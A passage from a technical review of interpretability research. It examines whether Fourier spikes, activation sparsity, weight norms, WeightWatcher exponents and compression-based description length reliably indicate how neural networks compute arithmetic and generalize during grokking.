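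They also described the inputs of individual neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts with only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, when every other neuron was held at its average. Replacing the true inputs of these neurons with the fitted ones kept roughly 75% of the performance. Each fit has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 for the whole set, which makes this description much longer than the one for the addition network. It also doesn't establish how the model builds the helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, but they couldn't isolate that computation.

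Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3 and reached a different conclusion. They tested all four basic operations, using only problems that the models answered correctly. For Llama3-8B they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

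Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtraction when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Many neurons following different rules each raise the correct answer's logit slightly, and together they make it the largest. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped with the problems covered by the rule by more than 60%. They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less.

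These figures measure different things. The 0.96 was measured on the circuit before anyone had explained its neurons, and the 91% is the share of neurons that were labelled. Neither figure measures how much of the behaviour the rules would reproduce by themselves. The 75% for GPT-J is closer to a test of an explanation, but it covers only the neurons' inputs and leaves their effect on the rest of the model unchanged.

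The two accounts mostly describe different levels, since the helix describes how the model encodes numbers and the rules describe how single neurons respond to that code. A neuron whose input is a wave of period 2 in a, and which is active only near the crests, also implements the rule "a is even". A rule for answers between 150 and 180 looks much like one crest of a slow wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found as one part of a more complex mechanism.

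They disagree about whether the neurons together amount to one algorithm, and the choice of model may explain some of this. Nikankin and colleagues concentrate on Llama3-8B. In the closely related Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses a modified algorithm. For GPT-J, the helix is the shorter description and has good causal support, but even for this model, nobody has an account as complete as the one for the addition network.

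### The same spikes with and without readable digits

Both accounts treat the periodic features as part of how the model adds, but the spikes alone are much weaker evidence of this than they seemed. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computed the spectra of number embeddings in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and in older word embeddings, such as GloVe. All of them had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The counts of each number from 0 to 999 in the training text had spikes at the same periods. Writers use round numbers more often than other numbers, which is enough to give the counts a period of 10.

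Fu and colleagues then checked whether the spikes come with usable information. They trained several architectures, most of them with around 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For each one they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read n mod T from the embedding of n. For T = 10 this means reading the last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa:

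κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100. The transformer scored 85 for the last digit, equivalent to an accuracy of about 87%, and 96 for telling even from odd. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent design, scored 78 and 95. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance on both, as did the raw frequencies. Yet the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, so ranking the models by that power would have put the LSTM ahead.

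### Why power at a period isn't enough

Fu and colleagues explain the mismatch with a theorem about two kinds of scatter. Sort the N numbers into T classes by their remainder, so that for T = 10 each class shares a last digit. Between-class scatter measures how far the average embeddings of the classes lie from the overall average. Within-class scatter measures how far the individual numbers lie from the average of their own class. Let Φ be the total power at period T and its harmonics, the faster waves that also repeat every T numbers. If T divides N, then

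Φ = N × (total between-class scatter)

If Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide, and a probe fitted by logistic regression, the method Fu and colleagues use, gets zero weights and performs at chance. Power at the period is therefore necessary for these probes. The theorem states this for every linear probe, which is slightly too broad. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, yet a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly.

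To show that power isn't sufficient, they construct an embedding that is a single number. Every n can be written as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the full blocks of T below it. For T = 10, the number 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. The embedding is

e(n) = Ar + Bm

The block term Bm has the same average in every class, so B has no effect on the between-class scatter or on Φ. It only spreads out the numbers within each class.

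With A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999, the between-class scatter is about 206 whatever B is. If B = 0.03, the within-class scatter is only 0.75, so the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, and a linear probe can separate them perfectly. If B = 5, the within-class scatter rises to about 20,800, and 338, 347 and 356 all land on the same point, 205. The thousand numbers now share 109 points, and each point holds at most one number with a given last digit, so no probe can classify more than 109 numbers (10.9%) correctly. The power at period 10 hasn't changed, and it is still 100 times the power at neighbouring frequencies. The theorem generalizes this by showing that, for any amount of power, there are embeddings from which no linear classifier can do more than marginally better than chance.

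Embeddings in these models have 1,024 dimensions, and a probe works well if, along some direction, the class averages differ while the numbers within each class stay close together. The spectrum loses this information because it sums the power over all dimensions. Fu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best separation that a given Φ allows. The bounds differ by a factor of T − 1 times the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class scatter along any direction. For the LSTM the condition number was 8,569, so at period 10 the bounds differ by a factor of about 77,000.

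The LSTM's actual separation was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced the LSTM's condition number to 1,048 and raised its score for the last digit from chance to 39.

### What the training data contribute

To find what causes the two properties, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer several times, each time removing some of the information the text carries about numbers.

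| Change during training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each separate segment of text | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each segment | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes were nearly identical in all six cases. The random draws preserve only how often each number appears and remove every connection between a number and the text around it. How often numbers appear is therefore enough to produce the spikes, but readable digits depend on the surrounding text.

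Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models, the original and the one trained on random draws, to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The original learned considerably faster. This is some evidence that readable digits are useful for arithmetic, although the model trained on random draws also missed everything else it could have learned about numbers from text.

Training on addition alone can also produce readable digits, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If it splits long numbers into groups of three digits, the network has to compute each group of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. Transformers trained this way on nine-digit addition developed sharp Fourier spikes and near-perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

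When every number and every answer fits into one token, the sums don't wrap around. In runs with this setup, the spectra varied with the random seed and the optimizer, and the probes stayed near chance. One of these runs still learned to answer new sums, so a network can add correctly without the expected peaks. This also helps explain the result for the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights, since its numbers were single tokens too.

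### Sparser activations on harder inputs

Sparsity scores also behave differently when computed on a model's activations for one input. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the last hidden state, which is the final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt. Their main score is the share of the vector's energy in its largest 5% or 10% of coordinates, and they also used the Hoyer measure. They computed both in the model's own coordinates, without a Fourier transform.

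Jin and colleagues found that the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B became sparser as mathematics problems became harder. Across the five difficulty levels of the MATH-500 test, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity was stronger than 0.89 for every score they plotted. Other Qwen2.5 models showed the same trend when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, or when the model was given a text that contradicted what it had learned. Longer contexts had the same effect. The pattern is noisy for individual questions, becomes clear only in averages over many of them, and is largely confined to the final layers.

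Jin and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. They trained small transformers from scratch on made-up facts and tracked the largest one. The top 5% of coordinates held 27.5% of the energy at the start and nearly 32% after about 1,300 steps, then fell back to about 28% by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed high. They interpret this to mean that the network first concentrates on a few features and later spreads well-learned inputs over many, which leaves unfamiliar inputs comparatively sparse. However, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was small in this experiment. At step 2,500, the top 5% held 29.6% of the energy for facts from the training set and 30.1% for the hardest new ones, and smaller networks had no consistent gap.

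The format of a prompt can affect sparsity more than its difficulty does. When a true, related statement came before a simple question, the top 5% of coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B held 57% of the energy. The share rose to 60% with a false statement and to 76% with a single random word. A random word is an unusual way to begin a prompt but not a difficult reasoning problem, so the result fits unfamiliarity better than difficulty. These percentages also depend on the choice of basis, and the last hidden state has no preferred axes in principle.

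In the addition network, the embedding's spectrum became sparser (its Gini coefficient rose) as the network cleaned up its solution. In the language model, late training makes the activations on familiar inputs less sparse. These results are compatible because the first concerns weights across all numbers and the second concerns activations for one prompt at a time. But sparser activations in a language model can't be taken as a sign of a cleaner solution, because they may just mean that the input is unfamiliar.

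### From a peak to a mechanism

A peak in a language model's spectrum is a good reason to fit a probe, and the probe often succeeds. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, and probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 scored above 98 on all of them. The score for the last digit was 99.4 on GPT-2-XL, so a probe can read digits from a model in whose embeddings Zhou and colleagues saw peaks.

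The absence of a prominent peak is harder to interpret. The largest of the eight, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84.4 for remainders modulo 7, although the standard spikes in its spectrum are at periods 2, 5 and 10. A peak can also disappear because of the length of the list being transformed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear peak at period 2 when they transformed GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers, but it disappeared when they added one more. The transform of a 361-entry list has no wave with a period of exactly 2, so it spreads the alternation between even and odd over neighbouring frequencies. Their patching tests confirmed that GPT-J uses this period.

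Even a readable circle doesn't show that a model computes with it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* how such circles can arise from word statistics. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them, so each row in a table of these co-occurrences is a shifted copy of the one before. The main axes of such a table are Fourier waves. Simple word-embedding models learn these axes, so they place the months on a circle without having to calculate a date. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" still indicated the time of year.

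In a language model, a peak at period 10 might help the model add or only reflect how often people write round numbers, and the peak's height doesn't show which. To show that a model uses a periodic feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answers change, as Zhou and colleagues did with their filters and Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their helix. Nanda and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the addition network, where they already had a formula for what each frequency should contribute.

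## Weight norm and other scores computed without an explanation

A Fourier score requires a basis, and a test that changes a feature requires an idea of what the feature does. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, requires neither. There is a good argument that a network with a low norm should also have a clean solution.

### Why small weights suggest a clean solution

Training with weight decay roughly minimizes the sum of the prediction loss and a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm. If two mechanisms produce the same logits, they have the same prediction loss, so the one with the smaller weight norm has the lower sum.

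This idea underlies Nanda and colleagues' explanation of grokking, and made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose the rotation algorithm needs a squared norm of 100 to produce logits of a certain size, while memorization needs 0.1 for each training pair. Memorization then needs 50 for 500 pairs, but 383 for the addition network's roughly 3,830 pairs. The two methods need the same squared norm at 1,000 pairs, and above that the rotation algorithm needs less.

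Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this into a general account in 2023. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it reaches the same loss with a smaller norm, and they explain grokking as the slow replacement of an inefficient memorizing circuit by an efficient general one. They also describe the reverse, which they call ungrokking, where a network that has already generalized loses this ability if its training continues on too few examples, as expected from the break-even point.

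The efficiency argument compares two mechanisms that one network learns from the same data. It doesn't imply that when two networks are trained separately, the one with the lower norm is cleaner.

In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed a stronger claim about the norm, that the solutions that generalize lie in a shell around the origin of weight space, at moderate norms. A network that starts with very large weights is outside this shell and can fit its training examples there with only small changes to its weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network reaches the shell, which takes longer when the decay is weaker. In support of this, they enlarged the initial weights of networks that recognize handwritten digits and found that these networks grokked too.

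The weight norm usually falls when weight decay is on. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs on modular addition and division in 384 configurations and tracked the norm in 20 of them. In the 14 runs with a real delay before generalization, the norm fell steadily after memorization. By the time the network generalized, the norm was typically 42% of its value when the network first fitted its training data.

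### The norm at which networks generalize

If there is a threshold, different networks should generalize at about the same norm. Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square norm (the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights) at grokking in five networks of width 512 that learned addition modulo 97. The norm started between 0.12 and 0.21 and averaged 0.0219 at grokking, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. A ReLU network and a GELU network grokked at norms of 0.0219 and 0.0225, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast a network reaches the threshold but not where the threshold is.

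The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The GELU network in that comparison had twice the weight decay of the ReLU network, and with equal decay the delays were 54,000 and 180,000 steps, a ratio of 3.3. Each figure comes from a single run. The lowest and highest of the five norms, 0.0160 and 0.0254, come from the same transformer trained with strong and weaker weight decay, so the threshold changes with the decay. The strongly decayed transformer also had the most concentrated Fourier spectrum in the study, but one case can't show that low norms and concentrated spectra go together.

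Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a much tighter pattern in a two-layer MLP. At modulus 59, the weight norm rose during memorization and then fell, and the network generalized when it reached about 55. This threshold stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training went from 30% to 65%. But it fell from 63 to 49 as weight decay increased from 0.3 to 3, and rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97, so even here the threshold holds only for one task and one strength of weight decay.

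They then tested whether the network has to reach this norm. After memorization, they rescaled all the weights by a common factor at every training step to hold the norm at a chosen value. They ran 16 networks for each combination of norm and learning rate. The results at the standard learning rate were as follows.

| Held norm | Relative to the norm at grokking in free training | Median steps until generalization |
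|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

Networks generalized at all four norms, so 55 is not a gate they have to pass through. The norm instead determines how long generalization takes. If ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at grokking in free training, the time follows

T ∝ exp(7.5ρ)

over most of the tested range, which means that each extra 10% of norm roughly doubles the wait. The same exponent fitted four different moduli. At ρ = 1.30 the delay was already shorter than the formula predicts.

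Two controls make the causal claim more convincing. Changing the norm once and then letting training continue normally had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back. Stronger weight decay also can't explain the long delays, since it only lowers the norm. It can explain the short delays, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that holding the norm below its usual value looks no different from training with more weight decay.

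In Kataria's runs, by contrast, the norm at memorization was almost uncorrelated with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.06 over 14 runs). The two results are compatible, because Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed throughout the delay before grokking, while Kataria measured it once and then let it fall. Kataria also reports that networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, but gives no figure for this. The learning rate and weight decay differed between runs, and raising either makes the norm shrink faster and grokking happen earlier, so this correlation is weak evidence that the faster shrinking caused the earlier grokking. The networks also differed in width, which makes their absolute norms hard to compare.

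### Networks that generalize while their weights grow

A network can generalize without its weight norm falling. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network still grokked, even though its norm rose during training.

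They explain grokking through lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ are the initial weights and ∇f is the sensitivity of the output to each of them. A lazy network fits its training data with the random features it started with. It generalizes only later, when it begins to learn features that suit the task. Large initial weights make training lazy, and so does multiplying the output by a large constant. Kumar and colleagues made grokking disappear or become more extreme by changing only this constant, both on handwritten digits and in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. They think the initial norm mattered in earlier experiments only because increasing it was one way to make training lazy.

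The shift may be less abrupt than this account suggests. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found that the internal representations of networks trained on modular addition and two other tasks were improving well before test accuracy rose.

Two studies from 2025 also found rising norms on modular addition. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Their MLP learned addition modulo 97 after a delay, and its weight norm increased. The two penalties can favor different solutions. The weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1 and a norm of 1, while (0.6, 0.6) have a larger sum, 1.2, but a smaller norm, about 0.85, so the penalty on absolute values favors the first pair and weight decay favors the second. Sparse weights like (1, 0) may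 well be easier to describe, in which case the norm would rank the two solutions in the wrong order.

The other study, *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), is a weaker counterexample. A transformer trained without weight decay generalized while its norm kept rising, but it was learning from the output probabilities of a second network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. Without this teacher, the transformer had not generalized after 15,000 steps of the same training. The result shows that a solution with a growing norm can generalize, but not that networks would find one as easily without a teacher.

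Rising norms are unsurprising under cross-entropy loss without weight decay. Once the correct answer has the highest logit on every training example, larger logits reduce the loss further, and the simplest way to get them is to increase the weights. This applies to both clean and memorized solutions.

The weight norm can also be uninformative when weight decay is on. *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognize handwritten digits and compared networks of the same depth trained on 5,000 and 7,000 images. The deep networks grokked with 5,000 images, while with 7,000 their test accuracy rose in two separate steps. The norm fell smoothly throughout training and was nearly the same for both training set sizes. The feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's activations occupy, clearly differed between the two sizes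 and changed when test accuracy did.

The weight norm therefore affects when some networks generalize, but in most networks it is a poor sign of cleanness. The experiment by Truong and colleagues is good evidence for the effect on timing in networks that learn modular addition without normalization layers. The delay at high norms only partly carried over to a second task, determining whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are switched on. Truong and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, trace the effect to how strongly the weights scale the network's output. Within one run with weight decay, a falling norm often means that the remains of memorization are disappearing. But networks with norms held at 46 and 71 both learned to add, so the norm's value doesn't show which kind of solution a network has.

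### One function, many norms

Even a perfect correlation between weight norm and cleanness would be easy to break, because weights with almost any norm can compute the same function. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weights 3 and 4 and an outgoing weight of 2 computes 3 + 4 = 7 for the inputs 1 and 1, and passes on 7 × 2 = 14. If we multiply the incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the neuron computes 70 and still passes on 70 × 0.2 = 14. This works for every input because ReLU only cuts off negative values, provided that any bias is also multiplied by 10.

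The squared norm has risen from 3² + 4² + 2² = 29 to 30² + 40² + 0.2² = 2,500.04, and the norm from 5.4 to 50, but describing what the neuron does takes no more words than before. In a layer of 512 neurons, each neuron's weights can be rescaled by a different factor.

Weight decay removes some of this freedom. Among all versions of the neuron that compute the same function, the squared norm is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. For this neuron the minimum is 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, twice the product of the two original norms. Long training with weight decay pushes each neuron towards this balance, which helps explain why norms are fairly consistent between similar toy networks. Without weight decay, or between networks trained in different ways, a difference in norm may reflect only how each neuron's weights happened to be scaled.

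Normalization layers add much more freedom to rescale weights without changing the output. The addition network has none, but almost all language models use them. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average from a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale. Before that last step, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In a typical language model, every block normalizes a running vector, uses the result as input, and adds its output to the running vector. Multiplying the embedding and the output weights of every block by 10 would leave the model's text exactly the same, because the normalization would cancel the change. Standard attention has a similar freedom, because its scores are products of two vectors, and one can grow while the other shrinks without changing the product.

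Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as they changed the amount of training data. Only the norm of the final output matrix, which comes after the last normalization and directly scales the logits, stayed within 3 to 5%. Holding this matrix or another group of weights at a higher norm at most roughly doubled the time to generalize. Without LayerNorm, the total norm had a much larger effect. The transformer generalized in 718 steps when held 15% below its usual norm and in about 74,000 when held 15% above it.

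In a pretrained network, the norm of the output matrix is probably more meaningful than the total norm. But every behaviour of the model uses that matrix, so a single norm would not distinguish a behaviour with a clean solution from one that depends on memorized examples.

### Activation sparsity, weight entropy and circuit complexity

In 2024, Golechha proposed three other scores to track grokking on more realistic tasks, partly because networks on such tasks also generalized while their weight norms rose. One of them, activation sparsity, is the share of activations that fall below a chosen threshold, averaged over neurons and training examples. It is high when most neurons are inactive on a typical input.

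Absolute weight entropy is

H = −Σ |w| · log |w|

summed over the weights, and Golechha suggested that a sharp fall in it signals generalization. Despite the name, it doesn't measure information as compression-based scores do, because the weights are not probabilities that add up to 1. The contribution of a weight grows until its size reaches about 0.37, then shrinks, and becomes negative above 1. The score can therefore fall simply because large weights have become larger.

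Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's answers change when 10% of its weights are set to zero. If p(j|x) is the probability of answer j for example x, and p′(j|x) is the probability after the change, the score is

Λ = Σₓ Σⱼ p(j|x) · log( p(j|x) / p′(j|x) )

A low score means that the network tolerates the damage, which Golechha linked to stable solutions that generalize. The calculation doesn't identify a circuit in the usual sense. It uses the training examples, so a network that has memorized them robustly can also get a low score.

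### WeightWatcher and networks that stop generalizing

WeightWatcher is an open-source tool that scores each layer from its weight matrix alone. For a matrix W with N rows, it computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as a power law, λ^(−α). The tool estimates α by fitting this power law to the largest eigenvalues. According to the theory behind it, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is close to random, one with α near 2 is ideal, and one with α below 2 is overfitted.

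A second test shuffles the entries of the matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the individual weights. Random matrix theory predicts how large the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix can be. For a square matrix whose entries have a variance of 1, for example, they should stay below about 4. WeightWatcher calls any eigenvalue far above this limit a correlation trap. Since shuffling has removed the pattern, a trap usually means that a few individual weights are extremely large.

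Prakash and Martin compared these scores with Golechha's and with the weight norm in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). Martin also wrote WeightWatcher. They trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then collapsed to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A useful score should distinguish the network at its peak from the same network after the collapse.

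The older scores did badly at this. The weight norm and activation sparsity kept rising through the collapse, as they had before it. Circuit complexity stayed low, as it would in a network that generalizes well. Weight entropy fell sharply, which Golechha interprets as a sign of generalization. The growth of large weights may explain this fall, since one weight in the first layer reached −14.78 and alone contributed about −40 to the entropy sum.

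*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) added a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 and had the same dimensions as the network of Nanda and colleagues. Its average test accuracy was 40% before grokking, peaked at 97%, and fell to 68% after the collapse. The WeightWatcher scores for both networks were as follows:

| Score | Before generalization | At the peak | After the collapse |
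|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Digits: traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Addition: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The exponent fell below 2 in the digit network, as the theory predicts for overfitting, but in the addition network it rose back almost to its value before grokking. You can't tell from an average of 3.9 alone whether the addition network has yet to generalize or has stopped generalizing. Traps were more consistent, since they appeared only after the collapse in both networks, but they are a poor measure of its severity. When Prakash and Martin trained the digit network with a little weight decay, two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second, although test accuracy fell only slightly.

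The weight norm may also be underrated. In a further run on digits with smaller initial weights, the average norm was 17.5 before generalization, 16.8 during it and 27.6 in the collapse, so a jump in the norm would have been a warning in that run.

The digit experiments have a more basic problem. They follow the recipe of Liu and colleagues, which multiplies the initial weights by eight and uses very few training images. Chou and colleagues found that the delay in this kind of experiment disappears under standard training. In their runs, the enlarged weights and small training set made the network's representations worse at first, and its final layer overfitted to the training images. They call the result spurious grokking. A score that performs well on these networks may be measuring the effects of an odd recipe, though this objection doesn't apply to the addition network.

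The addition network also allows a comparison of α with Fourier sparsity. In the saved copies that Prakash and Martin analyzed, three key frequencies held 28% of the embedding's energy before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% after the collapse. But after the collapse, the logits, averaged over all pairs, were still highest at the correct answer, and the same three frequencies still dominated them. The rotation algorithm had apparently survived under a lot of residue. This basis score clearly reflected the residue, and its direction was easier to interpret than α's, but computing it required knowing the right basis.

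Traps and exponents also depend on how neurons are scaled. Multiplying a whole layer by 10 leaves α unchanged because all the eigenvalues grow by the same factor. Scaling each ReLU neuron by a different factor changes the eigenvalues unevenly and can shift α without affecting any output. Prakash and Martin prove that a single sufficiently large weight creates a trap. Someone could therefore plant traps in a good network by enlarging one neuron's incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weights to match. Ordinary training is unlikely to do this, but the possibility shows that a trap is not in itself a fault in what the network computes.

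For pretrained networks, Prakash and Martin report only the exponents of OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both have unusually many layers with α below 2. Prakash and Martin suggest that this could harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they didn't test this, and they acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with exponents far above 2. Even if α were reliably linked to generalization, we couldn't use it to determine how long a description of the layer would have to be.

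## Description length of the weights and of the explanation

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object. It is closer than a norm or an exponent to the definition of a clean solution, because that definition depends on how long a description has to be. Researchers have measured description length for a network's weights and for explanations of how a network works. A network whose weights have a short description may still need a long explanation.

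### Bits for the model and bits for the data

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, ranks models by the length of a two-part code. A sender first transmits the model, then transmits the data in a code based on the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits in this code, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. The best model has the smallest total:

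total length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

In modular addition, one answer out of 113 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a plain list of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. A model that stores this list reduces the second part of the code to zero, but its first part is as long as the list, so it saves nothing. The trained addition network predicts so confidently that its second part is also far below one bit. However, its roughly 227,000 weights take up 7.3 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, more than 80 times as much as the list. The network's code can be shorter than the list only if most of those bits are unnecessary.

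The ideal value for the first part is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. No general procedure can compute it. To know that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell which of those would eventually print the weights and which would run forever. Any program that prints the weights gives an upper bound, so a small compressed file, counted together with its decompressor, proves that their complexity is low. A large file may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern. Ordinary compression software finds no pattern in the first million digits of π, for example, although a few lines of code can generate them.

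### Compressing a network while it groks

Ordinary compression works badly on neural networks because much of what their weights store is noise, left over from the random starting values and from training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, use the loss to decide what counts as noise, much as JPEG compression discards details of a photograph that the eye doesn't notice. They call this coarse-graining, and it works as follows:

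1. Approximate each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices (each the product of one column and one row), ordered from strongest to weakest. The procedure keeps the strongest ones until they make up a chosen share τ of the total strength, provided that this saves space.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Run the simplified network on the training data, and reject it unless its loss differs from the original loss by less than a tolerance ε.
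4. Compress the accepted numbers with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, choosing them in light of the earlier results, and keep the smallest file.

The first step can detect Fourier structure without being given the Fourier basis. If the addition network's embedding contained only its five key frequencies, ten rank-one matrices would reproduce it exactly. Storing them would take 10 × (113 + 128) = 2,410 numbers instead of the embedding's 14,464.

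DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The compressed size of a network starts low because an untrained network performs at chance, so even severe rounding hardly changes its loss. In the regularized networks, the size rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size rose and stayed high.

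These curves depend on a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the compressed size barely changed during training. Coarse-graining the weights improved compression by a factor of 30 to 40. Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and it did not show the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay. A reader could easily have mistaken a flat curve from a weaker compressor for evidence that the networks were not getting simpler.

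The main experiments also used a generous tolerance, ε = 1. At that setting, a network whose training loss was near zero can drop to a typical probability of about 37% for the right answer, so the recorded size may be that of a noticeably worse network. However, the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances. A more serious problem is that the most compressible networks were trained with a penalty that favours matrices with a few dominant singular values. The first step of the procedure exploits this property, so their files are small partly because they were trained towards the score.

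The raw weights of a network this size take up about 900 kilobytes. Compressing them by a factor of 30 to 40 still leaves 20 to 30 kilobytes, while the complete list of answers to the task fits into 11. Accordingly, DeMoss and colleagues found that none of their networks was small enough for a standard formula, which bounds test error by training error plus complexity, to guarantee anything useful. A fall in compressed size is good evidence that a network is getting simpler, but the compressed file is still far longer than a written description of the rotation algorithm.

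### Range and precision

DeMoss and colleagues argue that the weight norm can't replace a measure of this kind, and their reason goes beyond the networks that generalize while their norm rises. The information that one positive weight can hold is about

I = log₂(λ/δ)

where λ is its largest possible value and δ is the smallest difference that matters. A weight between 0 and 8 that moves in steps of 0.5 has 16 possible values, which is 4 bits. If training shrinks the range to between 0 and 1 but the steps shrink to 1/16, the weight still holds 4 bits. Weight decay limits only the range, and DeMoss and colleagues report that networks do go on storing detail in the fine digits. They therefore add random noise to the weights during training, which makes digits below the noise level useless.

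Information can also be spread across a whole matrix, so it can't be seen by looking at weights individually. A matrix's effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. This rank fell as the regularized networks generalized, but stayed near its maximum in the unregularized ones.

### Counting linear pieces and repeated blocks

Two other scores measure complexity without compressing a file. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimate how many different linear functions a network uses, which they call the linear mapping number. They move in a straight line between the hidden activations for two inputs and check whether the logits also change in a straight line. If so, one linear function is enough for both inputs. They repeat this for all pairs to get a table of similarities, then use a formula based on the table's eigenvalues to estimate the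 number of groups of inputs that share a linear function.

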